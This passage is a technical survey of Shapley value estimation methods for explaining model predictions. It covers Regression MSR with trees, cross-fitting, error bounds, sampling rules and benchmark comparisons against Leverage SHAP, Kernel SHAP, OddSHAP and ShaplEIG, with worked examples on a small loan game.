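| Small decision tree | 8, 5, 0, 0 | 9.5, 6.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 33 | 30 |

Without subtraction, the score of {1,2} enters the estimate as 63 points. Subtracting the baseline reduces this to 13, and subtracting the linear fit reduces it to −2. Subtracting the exact linear fit gives an estimate with the same variance as Leverage SHAP with independent draws, since both depend on the same residuals.

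The tree checks only whether features 1 and 2 are present, and returns 50 for neither, 56 for feature 1 alone, 53 for feature 2 alone and 63 for both. It captures the interaction between features 1 and 2 but misses the one among features 2, 3 and 4. With single draws, the tree gives a fifth of the variance that the linear fit does. With pairs, the linear fit gives lower variance, because pairing already removes the variance from two-way interactions and the tree misses the whole three-way one. A tree that captured both interactions would leave no residuals and so no variance.

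### Why trees need a correction

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP return the Shapley values of the function they fit. In their conference slides, *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, Witter, Liu and Musco ask what happens if that function is more flexible. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are an obvious candidate because they fit tabular data well and their Shapley values are quick to compute.

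The calculation treats each leaf of a tree as a small game. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains a particular set of a features and lacks b others. Let ℓ be the leaf's value. If we add the features in a random order, a required feature completes the conditions with probability (a−1)! b!/(a+b)!, so it receives ℓ times that probability. A feature that must be absent receives −ℓ a! (b−1)!/(a+b)!, and all other features receive nothing.

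For feature 1 in the small tree, the leaves with values 50, 56, 53 and 63 contribute −25, 28, −26.5 and 31.5, which add up to 8. For feature 2, they contribute −25, −28, 26.5 and 31.5, which add up to 5. This calculation doesn't require listing all the coalitions. Witter and colleagues extend this approach to Banzhaf values and other weighted averages of marginal contributions.

But the Shapley values of a fitted tree generally differ from those of v, even if the tree was trained on every coalition. The regression theorem shows that a linear function fitted to every coalition with the right weights and constraints has the same Shapley values as v. In the loan game, the tree's attributions are 8, 5, 0 and 0, so the correction must add 0, 2, 2 and 2. When the sample includes all the coalitions, the correction is exact, so Regression MSR is consistent for any f.

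### Fitting and correcting on the same coalitions

The estimate is unbiased if f is fixed before the coalitions used to correct it are drawn. If f is fitted to those same coalitions, its residuals on them are no longer typical of its residuals elsewhere.

For a linear f, the effect is total. Witter and colleagues prove that if the program fits f as Leverage SHAP does, the correction on the same sample is exactly zero. Least squares picks the coefficients at which no small change can reduce the weighted error. Under the efficiency constraint, this means that for every feature i,

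Σ ω(S) [v(S) − f(S)] (zᵢ − s/n) = 0

where the sum covers the sampled coalitions and ω(S) is the coalition's weight in the regression, w(s) divided by its probability of inclusion. The MSR multiplier has the same form, since cᵢ(S) = n w(s) (zᵢ − s/n). The correction therefore adds up the same products, and the regression has already set their sum to zero.

For example, fitting the loan game's four single-feature coalitions gives coefficients of 8.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and all four residuals are −2.5. For feature 1, the factors nzᵢ − s are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so their products with the residuals sum to zero. The correction therefore leaves the estimate at 8.5, although the true value is 8. When f is linear and the correction uses the same data as the fit, Regression MSR is equivalent to Leverage SHAP and has the same bias.

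No such identity holds for trees, but they have a similar problem. If a tree fits every sampled coalition exactly, its residuals on those coalitions are zero, so the correction is zero too. The estimate is then just the tree's own Shapley values, however badly the tree predicts the other coalitions. If the tree fits the sample less closely, the correction is usually too small.

### Cross-fitting

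Cross-fitting fits f on one part of the sample and corrects it on the other, then swaps the two parts and averages the results. It uses every evaluation for both fitting and correction, but never corrects a function with the evaluations used to fit it.

A regression through the origin on the points (1,1) and (2,4) shows that correcting the fit with a separate draw removes the bias. Fitting both points gives a slope of 1.8, and the average of x² is 2.5. Suppose we make two random draws, fit a slope b to the first, and correct b by adding x(y − bx)/2.5, where (x, y) is the second draw.

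- If the first draw is (1,1), b is 1. The second draw either leaves it at 1 or raises it to 2.6, for an average of 1.8.
- If the first draw is (2,4), b is 2. The second draw either lowers it to 1.6 or leaves it at 2, again for an average of 1.8.

After we swap the draws and average, the estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 0.215. Ordinary least squares on the same two draws has a bias of −0.15 and a mean squared error of 0.17. The simpler unbiased slope, which divides by 2.5 without fitting anything first, has a variance of 0.98. Cross-fitting avoids most of the simpler slope's extra variance, but in this tiny sample it is a little less accurate than the biased regression.

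Suppose Witter and colleagues' algorithm runs on the loan game with two folds and a linear f. It draws six complementary pairs of coalitions, with coalition sizes equally likely, and splits the pairs at random between the folds. Fold A gets {1}, {2} and {3} with their complements, and fold B gets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} with theirs.

1. Fit f on fold A. Its coefficients are 8, 8, 3 and 0.
2. Correct this fit on fold B. The residuals of a coalition and its complement are equal in two of the three pairs and cancel. In the third pair they are −2 for {1,4} and −8 for {2,3}, which changes the estimate by 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 1.5, to 9.5, 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5.
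3. Fit f on fold B, which gives 9.5, 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and correct it on fold A. The result is 7, 8, 3 and 1.
4. Average the two corrected estimates to get 8.25, 7.25, 2.25 and 1.25.

The true values are 8, 7, 2 and 2. Leverage SHAP's regression on all six pairs gives 8.5, 7.2, 2.2 and 1.1, so the two methods nearly agree.

Splitting the evaluations into two folds leaves only half of them for fitting each function. With k folds, the program fits k functions, each on all the folds but one, and uses the left-out fold to correct that function. Witter and colleagues use ten folds in their experiments, so they fit each function on 90% of the sample.

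### The error bound

Their Theorem 2.1 states that the estimates are unbiased with two or more folds. It also bounds the error when the draws are independent and with replacement. For Shapley values, if m is at least k²n/(εδ), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε Σ [v(S) − f(S)]² w(s) / (C(n,s) D(S))

Here f is whichever of the k fitted functions has the largest sum on the right. The formula applies to coalitions of sizes 1 to n − 1. The empty and full coalitions add nothing if f matches v on them, as Leverage SHAP's linear fit does. With leverage score sampling, the right side becomes ε(n − 1) times the regression's weighted squared error. For the exact linear fit in the loan game, that is ε × 3 × 13.5 = 40.5ε.

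The proof bounds the error one fold at a time. Fixing the training data also fixes f, and the average squared error of the correction is then at most k/m times a weighted sum of squared residuals. Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound that fails with probability at most δ/k, so the chance that any of the k bounds fails is at most δ.

Leverage SHAP's guarantee requires an extra n log n evaluations to ensure that the matrix it inverts is accurate. The correction in Regression MSR inverts no matrix, so this theorem does not require those extra evaluations. But the theorem does not guarantee that f will fit well, and its constants are very conservative. For 100 features, ten folds and ε = δ = 0.1, it requires a million evaluations, 250 times as many as the main experiments used.

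Witter and colleagues also use the bound to decide how to draw coalitions. For trees, they choose D so that the bound is proportional to the average squared error that the trees minimise in training. For Shapley values, this makes the probability of each size s from 1 to n−1 proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)). With 100 features, size 1 is then about 5 times as likely as size 50. It is about 25 times as likely under Kernel SHAP, and the two sizes are equally likely under Leverage SHAP. Linear MSR, the version with a linear f, uses leverage scores when estimating Shapley values.

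However, a function with a smaller training error does not always give a smaller variance. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* proposes a related cross-fitted estimator, EASE, that chooses f to minimise the variance itself and uses a pilot sample to choose the sampling probabilities. The loan game shows why choosing f this way can help. With single draws, subtracting 50 + 6x₁ + 3x₂ gives a total variance of 73/m, compared with 162/m for the exact linear fit. The coefficients of this f sum to 9 instead of 19, but f does not have to satisfy the efficiency constraint because the correction adds the missing points. With pairs, the exact linear fit has the lower variance, 18/m compared with 70/m.

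### Sampling without replacement

Drawing the same coalition twice wastes an evaluation, so Witter and colleagues' program draws distinct coalitions for models with fewer than 50 features. Cross-fitting then needs a different correction, because the held-out draws represent only the coalitions that f was not trained on, whereas draws with replacement can repeat training coalitions and so represent all coalitions. Trees usually fit coalitions outside their training data worse, so scaling up the held-out residuals to all coalitions would make the correction too large and reintroduce bias.

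The program therefore adds the exact residual of each training coalition once, and uses the held-out coalitions to represent only those outside the training set. For example, the loan game has six coalitions of two features. Suppose the sample contains four of them, three for training and one held out. The held-out coalition represents itself and the two outside the sample, so it gets a weight of 3. If a tree reproduces its three training coalitions exactly and is 2 points too low on each of the others, the residuals sum to 6. Multiplying the held-out residual of 2 by 3 gives this total, while a weight of 6, which would make the held-out coalition represent all six, would give 12.

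This correction keeps the estimate unbiased for any type of f. When the sample includes all coalitions of a given size, that size adds no variance. The program also keeps each coalition in the same fold as its complement. Witter and colleagues extend their error bound to sampling without replacement, with an extra factor of two, but only for unpaired draws. For paired draws, they prove that the estimate is unbiased but assess its variance only through experiments.

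### Accuracy on eight datasets

The experiments use eight datasets with 12 to 101 features. For the four with fewer than 30 features, Witter and colleagues trained a neural network and calculated the true Shapley values from all the coalitions. For the other four, they trained a random forest and used the leaf-by-leaf calculation. Missing features take their values from a single baseline input. Tree MSR fits its trees with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees.

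The table gives mean squared errors divided by the squared size of the true Shapley values, in millionths. The figures are from the revised version of the paper, and every method had 40n evaluations.

| Dataset | Features | Leverage SHAP | Linear MSR | Tree MSR | Leverage SHAP ÷ Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 543 | 829 | 17.4 | 31 |
| Forest Fires | 13 | 78.7 | 55.4 | 29.4 | 2.7 |
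| Real Estate | 15 | 0.0129 | 0.0199 | 0.0196 | 0.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | 1,910 | 2,200 | 620 | 3.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 973 | 1,030 | 314 | 3.1 |
| Independent | 60 | 78.9 | 95.4 | 70.6 | 1.1 |
| NHANES | 79 | 9.29 | 8.37 | 0.0333 | 279 |
| Communities | 101 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 2.5 |
| Mean | | 457 | 535 | 135 | 3.4 |

The factor of 3.4 is a ratio of average errors, and Bike Sharing alone accounts for about half of Leverage SHAP's average. The ratios for individual datasets range from 0.7 to 279. Tree MSR is less accurate than Leverage SHAP only on Real Estate, where both errors are negligible. Tree MSR's average error was also 6.5 times lower than that of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP and 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's.

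The four larger datasets are an easy test for Tree MSR because it uses trees to approximate a random forest. But Tree MSR also had the lower error on three of the four neural networks. Those networks had at most 16 inputs, so it is uncertain how well trees can approximate an image or language model with many more.

Tree MSR's advantage over Leverage SHAP grows with the number of evaluations. When the model was a neural network or a random forest, Witter and colleagues found that the linear function soon stopped getting better at predicting v, while the trees kept improving. With small budgets, Tree MSR was only comparable to earlier methods, which Witter and colleagues list as a limitation. An overfitted tree can even have larger residuals on new coalitions than a linear function would, and although cross-fitting keeps the resulting estimate unbiased, it cannot keep the variance low.

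The correction can make estimates of interactions between features worse. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) applies it to trees that estimate the joint effect of several features. The variance of the correction grows with the size of v and the number of features, and exponentially with the number of features in an interaction. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, therefore applies the correction only where it is expected to help, and otherwise leaves the bias of the trees uncorrected.

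Regression MSR improves most on earlier methods when the target is not the Shapley value. Banzhaf values and most other weighted averages of marginal contributions have no efficiency constraint, so some earlier regression methods must also estimate the total. Across a range of such averages, including the Shapley value, Tree MSR's mean error was 390 times lower than that of the best earlier general-purpose estimator on the larger datasets and 243 times lower on the smaller ones. Later work such as *ShapleyOG* treats Regression MSR as one of the leading baselines.

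### The price of removing the bias

Linear MSR and Tree MSR are cross-fitted in these experiments, so their estimates are unbiased. In an appendix, Witter and colleagues compare them with versions that use all the samples for both fitting and correction. The table gives their results for Shapley values at 40n evaluations, with ten runs per dataset and errors in millionths. The last column is the cross-fitted version's running time divided by the all-samples version's.

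| Fitted function | Features | Error, cross-fitted | Error, all samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Under 30 | 772 | 483 | 1.4 |
| Linear | 30 or more | 298 | 302 | 3.7 |
| Trees | Under 30 | 167 | 295 | 7.7 |
| Trees | 30 or more | 103 | 220 | 5.5 |

With trees, removing the bias makes the estimates more accurate. The error of the all-samples version is 1.8 times higher on the smaller datasets and 2.1 times higher on the larger ones, even though each of its functions is trained on the whole sample. The only drawback of cross-fitting is the extra computing time needed to train ten ensembles instead of one, which matters little when evaluating v is slow.

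With a linear function, cross-fitting does not reduce the error on average. The all-samples version is Leverage SHAP, whose bias is already small, so cross-fitting has little bias to remove. The errors are nearly equal on the larger datasets, but on the smaller ones the cross-fitted error is 60% higher. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because Leverage SHAP's average error on different samples of the same four datasets was 633 in the main comparison, almost a third higher than the 483 in this table. In the main comparison, Linear MSR's average error over all eight datasets was 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's, although its error was lower on three of them.

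With linear functions, the cross-fitted and all-samples versions should be almost equally accurate in large samples, because both behave as if they subtracted the exact linear fit. Across 112 combinations of dataset and type of value, the cross-fitted version was more accurate in 53 with linear functions and in 90 with trees. Witter and colleagues recommend the all-samples version when running time is the main concern and cross-fitting otherwise. For Shapley values with a linear function, however, these results give little reason to cross-fit unless the user needs an unbiased estimate.

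## What the estimators share and where they differ

All the estimators evaluate v on a sample of coalitions and turn the results into n attributions. The table lists what each one samples, how it combines the values, and what its variance depends on.

| Estimator | What it samples | How it combines the values | Biased? | Consistent? | Variance depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Monte Carlo draws | Coalitions without feature i, evaluated before and after i joins | Averages the differences | No | Yes | Marginal contributions |
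| Permutation sampling | Random orders of the features | Averages each feature's change when it joins | No | Yes | Marginal contributions |
| MSR and unbiased Kernel SHAP | Random coalitions | Weighted average over all draws | No | Yes | v, less anything subtracted first |
| Kernel SHAP | Coalitions drawn by the kernel | Linear regression | Slightly | Yes | Residual of the linear fit |
| SHAP library | All the smallest and largest coalitions, others drawn by the kernel | Linear regression | Slightly | If it keeps every feature | Residual of the linear fit |
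| Leverage SHAP | Complementary pairs, all sizes equally likely | Weighted linear regression | Slightly | Yes | Residual of the linear fit |
| OddSHAP | Complementary pairs | Regression with selected odd interaction terms | Yes | Yes, from 10n evaluations | Odd part of that fit's residual |
| Tree MSR | Coalitions, with middle sizes somewhat rarer | Shapley values of fitted trees plus an averaged correction | No, if cross-fitted | Yes | Residual of the trees |

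The last column explains most of the measured differences in accuracy.

### One framework for both kinds of estimator

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025) derives Kernel SHAP, unbiased Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP from the closed-form solution of the full regression. Unbiased Kernel SHAP uses the exact matrix A′A, while Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP estimate it from the sampled rows.

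The framework leaves three other choices open. The first is λ, the number of points to subtract from v for each feature in a coalition. Covert and Lee's unbiased estimator uses λ = 0, while Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP use the equal split, Δ/n. The second is whether the same coalition can appear twice. The third is qₛ, the probability of drawing a coalition of size s. The paper analyses Kernel SHAP's rule, where qₛ is proportional to 1/(s(n−s)); Leverage SHAP's rule, where all sizes are equally likely; and a compromise proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)), which Tree MSR also uses.

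For any function x of coalitions, let

G(x) = Σ n avgₛ(x²) / (s(n−s) qₛ)

where the sum runs over sizes 1 to n−1. This is the quantity in the variance formulas for single draws. In the loan game, G of the residuals is 167 under Kernel SHAP's rule and 162 under Leverage SHAP's. Suppose we want the estimate to lie within a distance ε of the Shapley values with probability at least 1 − δ. The following numbers of draws are enough:

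- Unbiased estimator: G(t)/(δε²), where t = v(z) − v(no features) − λs
- Regression estimator: a constant times G(e)/(δε²) + log(n/δ)/min qₛ, where e is the residual of the exact fit

These are the first guarantees for Kernel SHAP that hold at a finite sample size. Sampling without replacement satisfies the same bounds, with m as the expected number of evaluations. It can do better, because a coalition that is certain to be in the sample adds no error.

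The extra term for regression comes from estimating A′A. The sample has to contain enough coalitions of every size, so the size least likely to be drawn determines how large the term is. With 100 features, 1/min qₛ is about 142 under the compromise, compared with 99 for Leverage SHAP's rule and 259 for Kernel SHAP's. The constants in the proof are loose, and for Leverage SHAP's rule with a 10% failure probability, the guarantee applies only after about 8,000 draws.

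### When each kind needs fewer evaluations

Under Leverage SHAP's rule with the equal split subtracted, G(t) = G(e) + (n−1)D, because the exact residual is perpendicular to the linear fit. Here D is the squared distance between the Shapley values and the equal split. The unbiased estimator's variance is (G(t) − D)/m, and the regression's is about G(e)/m in large samples, so the unbiased estimator has an extra variance of (n−2)D/m. In the loan game, this raises the variance from 162/m to 223.5/m. With 100 features, the extra variance is 98D/m, which can be far larger than G(e)/m.

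Regression therefore needs fewer evaluations when the attributions differ a lot, the linear function fits well, and the sample is large enough to estimate A′A. The unbiased estimator is competitive when the attributions are nearly equal or the sample is too small for a stable regression. It can also outperform regression with a different λ, as in the game where the score rises only when every feature is present.

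The sampling rule matters less than the choice between regression and averaging. *A Unified Framework* shows that Kernel SHAP's rule makes G at most about log n times larger than Leverage SHAP's rule does, but can make it smaller by a factor of up to about n/log n. An appendix constructs a game where Kernel SHAP has this largest advantage. The score depends only on how many features are present, and it is linear in that number except for a bonus when nearly all or nearly none are present. All the residuals are therefore at these extremes, which Leverage SHAP samples less often than Kernel SHAP does.

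For 100 features, the range is narrower than these orders suggest. Leverage SHAP is better by a factor of at most 2.6, and Kernel SHAP by at most about 10. The compromise is never more than 1.5 times worse than Leverage SHAP's rule or 2.8 times worse than Kernel SHAP's, so it is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about v.

*Adalina* tightens the bound for unbiased estimators by treating the attributions as one vector instead of bounding each separately. If no value of v exceeds C in absolute value, this replaces the factor 1/δ with 4 log(2/δ). For a failure probability δ of 1%, the factor falls from 100 to about 21. Under this assumption, the compromise is the only rule that minimizes the bound, which then grows in proportion to n. With the other two rules, it grows in proportion to n log n.

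Since G(t) and G(e) depend on all the values of v, these bounds are mainly useful for comparing sampling rules. *A Unified Framework* also proves that, for regression, the ratio of two rules' mean squared errors approaches the ratio of their G(e) values as the sample grows. This result requires a technical condition on how often very large errors occur.

### Tests on tables and images

The same paper tested these estimators on boosted trees with 4 to 101 features. On all four of the larger datasets, regression had a lower error with Leverage SHAP's rule than with Kernel SHAP's. With replacement and 16,384 evaluations, the median error was about 40% lower on Communities, Correlated and Independent, and 17% lower on NHANES. The compromise's error fell between those of the two rules on all four. These results are useful support for Musco and Witter's because they come from a separate group whose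 own proposal was the compromise.

The comparison between regression and the SHAP library is harder to trust. On Communities, the paper reports median relative errors of 0.000013 for its own regression with kernel sampling and 0.00104 for the library. Both run nearly the same paired regression, so a factor of 80 is implausible. Multiplying the smaller figure by 101, the number of features, gives 0.0013, which is close to the library's figure, so some errors may have been averaged over the features and others summed. This conjecture would also explain why regression appears 25 to 44 times more accurate when sampling with replacement than without it on Correlated, Independent and NHANES.

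With Leverage SHAP's rule, the unbiased estimator's error on Communities was 0.0117, which does agree with the theory. With pairs, the linear part of v alone should contribute a relative error of up to 2(n−2)/m, or 0.012. If the regression errors need rescaling, regression was about 15 times as accurate as the unbiased estimator there, rather than 1,500 times.

The image experiments used random forests, for which exact Shapley values are available. The MNIST digit images had 64 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 colour photographs had 3,072 inputs. The table shows the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the true values, averaged over ten images.

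| Data | Evaluations | Unbiased | Regression | SHAP library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 0.153 | 0.0202 | 0.0303 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.00066 | 0.00112 |
| MNIST | 100,000 | 0.00080 | 0.000067 | 0.000092 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 61.3 | 1.21 | 1,800,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 29.4 | 1.47 | 51,800 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 2.93 | 6.60 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.572 |

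On MNIST, regression is 8 to 12 times as accurate as the unbiased estimator at these three budgets. On CIFAR-10, no method is useful with 10,000 evaluations or fewer, because giving every input an equal share takes two evaluations and, with a relative error of at most 1, is more accurate than every method in those rows.

Regression also gets worse on CIFAR-10 between 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations. A likely reason is that 10,000 paired evaluations provide only 5,000 independent rows for 3,071 unknowns, barely enough to determine the coefficients, so small changes in the sample can move them a lot. With 1,000 evaluations there are too few rows to determine them, and the shortest solution stays fairly close to the equal split. The unbiased estimator doesn't have this unstable range and is more accurate at 10,000 evaluations.

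At 100,000 evaluations, regression was slightly ahead again. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true values, compared with 0.66 for the unbiased estimator, but regression took about 50 minutes, compared with 5 for the unbiased estimator.

### A benchmark that includes neural networks

*An Odd Estimator* (Fumagalli et al.) compares a wider range of methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models. Two are neural networks: a DistilBERT sentiment classifier applied to 14-token film reviews, and a vision transformer that takes each image as 16 patches. The other six are boosted trees with 15 to 101 features. Every method used paired sampling and roughly 100 model evaluations per feature.

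The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by Leverage SHAP's, so values below 1 indicate lower error than Leverage SHAP. The last row gives each method's average rank among all the methods in the benchmark.

| Model | Features | MSR | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real Estate | 15 | 82 | 16 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
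| Vision transformer | 16 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 690 | 3.4 | 1 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Independent | 60 | 135 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Correlated | 60 | 84 | 5.6 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES | 79 | 76 | 5.6 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Communities | 101 | 48 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Average rank | | 7.75 | 5.62 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

On NHANES, for example, the mean squared errors were 0.00062 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00024 for Regression MSR and 0.000058 for OddSHAP. The benchmark does not rank Kernel SHAP itself.

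The order of the methods on individual problems sometimes differed from their average ranks. Regression MSR was the most accurate method on both neural networks, but on Breast Cancer and Correlated its trees did worse than Leverage SHAP's linear function. PolySHAP with three-way terms was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on Real Estate but no more accurate than Leverage SHAP on the neural networks.

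A fixed experimental design that assumes no interactions among five or more features had the lowest error on Breast Cancer, about a seventh of OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT, where such interactions are substantial, the design's error was 20 times Leverage SHAP's.

MSR's disadvantage also depends on the type of model. Its error is 3 to 10 times Leverage SHAP's on the neural networks and 48 to 690 times on the trees. This may be because a linear function fits the networks less well, in which case the variance formulas imply that regression removes less of the variance. On the trees, permutation sampling has much lower error than MSR even though it uses each evaluation for at most two features, so the marginal contributions there must vary much less than v does.

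The ranking changes again with smaller budgets. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP uses only its fitted trees, and Fumagalli and colleagues found it about as accurate as Regression MSR or Leverage SHAP.

### Choosing coalitions as the results come in

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP fix their sampling probabilities before the first evaluation. Those probabilities depend only on a coalition's size, so both methods sample important and irrelevant features alike. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to choose the next coalition.

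Their method models v with a Gaussian process, in which the correlation between two coalitions' values falls with each feature that is in one coalition but not the other. Suppose the program has learned a factor of 0.5 each for features 1 and 2 in the loan game and 0.9 each for features 3 and 4. The correlation between {1,2} and {1,2,3} is then 0.9, and between {1,2} and {3} it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. After evaluating {1,2}, the program can predict {1,2,3} fairly well, so evaluating {1,2,3} as well adds less information.

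At each step, the program picks the coalition expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values (the one with the largest expected information gain). This gain has an explicit formula because Shapley values are a linear function of v. The program then evaluates the coalition, updates the factors and repeats.

Rundel and colleagues prove that ShaplEIG's estimate is exact once the method has evaluated every coalition. Their evidence that it beats earlier methods comes from experiments on games with 8 to 101 players, where each evaluation requires heavy computation, such as retraining a model without some of its features or training examples. With small evaluation budgets, ShaplEIG consistently needed fewer evaluations than the best existing estimators to reach the same accuracy.

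The drawback is that updating the Gaussian process after every evaluation can take hours or days in total when there are many features or evaluations. *ShapleyOG* reduces this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. It fits only the odd part of v, which halves the number of data points. It also computes the Shapley values' covariances with a faster numerical method and updates the correlation factors only occasionally.

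The paper compares methods at equal total time, including the time spent evaluating v. On average, ShapleyOG had a lower error than Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP once each evaluation took a tenth of a second, provided that several thousand evaluations were enough. At that speed, 3,000 evaluations take five minutes. For a small tree model that returns a prediction in microseconds, the time is better spent on extra evaluations for one of the simpler methods.

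### What matters in large samples

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that, in large samples, most of these estimators behave as if they subtracted some function from v. The leading part of the error then has total variance V/m, where V depends only on that function and the sampling probabilities, and any bias is in the remainder.

If R is the mean square of the remainder, the relative difference between the mean squared error and V/m is at most 2√(mR/V) + mR/V. If the remainder's mean square is 1% of the leading part's, the mean squared error is within 21% of V/m. For Leverage SHAP, the paper's bounds show that the remainder is negligible once m is a large enough multiple of n(log n)². For 100 features, n(log n)² is about 2,100. The corresponding figure for Kernel SHAP was 45,000, which suggests that Leverage SHAP reaches its large-sample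 behaviour sooner.

Accepting some bias gives no advantage in the leading part of the error, because the corrected Monte Carlo estimator with a fixed function has a mean squared error of exactly V/m at every sample size. Regression is useful because it can find a good function from the same evaluations with little extra computation.

EASE, the paper's own estimator, uses its pilot sample to improve the function and the probabilities of the coalition sizes in turn. In the loan game, the best size probabilities for the exact linear fit are about 24%, 36% and 39%. They lower the variance only from 162/m under Leverage SHAP's rule to 156/m, whereas the better linear function lowered it to 73/m. In the paper's experiments, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations.

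*Adalina* adapts more simply, by subtracting the average of the sampled values from every evaluation. This removes most of the variance caused by a high baseline. Pairing already cancels any constant, so combining the two directly gains nothing. Instead, the paper pairs the coalitions first and then applies the method to the odd part of v. For Shapley values, subtracting the equal split sometimes worked much better than subtracting the average.

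### Which estimator suits which case

When very few evaluations are possible, the number per feature matters more than the total. The CIFAR-10 results show that paired regression can be unstable even with about three evaluations per feature. If each evaluation takes a lot of compute and there are at most about 100 features, the evidence is strongest for the adaptive methods. With thousands of features and only hundreds of evaluations, it is better to group the inputs, for example into image patches, than to look for a better estimator.

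Noise in v makes the estimators more alike, but the sampling rule still matters a little. With 100 features, independent noise of variance σ² adds about 1,025σ²/m to the total variance under both Kernel SHAP's and Leverage SHAP's rules, but about 812σ²/m under the compromise. When noise dominates, the compromise therefore needs about a fifth fewer evaluations for the same variance. Interaction terms and trees help less then, and they can overfit the noise.

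Methods that can fit interactions do better when interactions are strong. OddSHAP has the best results so far for tree models, given at least 50 to 100 evaluations per feature. Regression MSR did best on both neural networks in the benchmark, slightly ahead of OddSHAP. With fewer evaluations, Leverage SHAP is a reasonable default because it needs no tuning and its linear function has few coefficients to estimate.

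Bias matters when very many explanations are averaged, and cross-fitted Tree MSR is then usually a better choice than unbiased Kernel SHAP. For averages of a few hundred explanations or fewer, Leverage SHAP's bias is unlikely to matter if each run has many evaluations per feature. Analysts who average millions of very small runs should use an unbiased method.

Confidence intervals are easiest to compute for Kernel SHAP and its unbiased version, which have variance formulas for independent draws. For any other estimator, one can split the budget into separate runs and use the spread of their results. On the loan game, the average of ten Kernel SHAP runs of 100 draws each has a standard deviation of about 0.18 for feature 1 and a bias of only −0.005, so the bias hardly affects the interval. Splitting works badly if each run has too few evaluations for a stable regression.

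The Gaussian processes in ShaplEIG and *ShapleyOG* also provide a standard deviation for each attribution. It measures uncertainty assuming that v resembles a typical function from the fitted process. If v does not, an interval based on the standard deviation can be too narrow, and the coalitions cannot be used to correct it because they were not sampled at random.

### Who runs the tests, and on which models

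Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods. Witter co-wrote the papers that introduced Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG. Fumagalli co-wrote the last three and the paper that introduced ShaplEIG. Their benchmarks share datasets and software, and each new method did well in the paper that introduced it. The results can still be correct, and these papers report cases where an older method wins. But choices such as tree depth, budgets and default settings can favour the method the researchers know best.

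The models tested are a bigger limitation. Measuring an estimator's error requires exact Shapley values, and with more than about 20 features these are usually available only for trees and other models with special structure. All the models in *A Unified Framework* and *Adalina* were trees. The neural networks in Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmark had at most 16 inputs, few enough to evaluate every coalition.

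The rankings for large problems therefore describe tree ensembles, whose interactions mostly involve few features. Testing on trees probably favours OddSHAP and Tree MSR, since both use trees. For a neural network with 100 inputs, a very long run of an unbiased estimator could replace the exact values as the reference. If that reference had a relative error of 1%, the test could still detect tenfold differences like those between many of these methods on trees, as long as the errors being compared were well above 1%.
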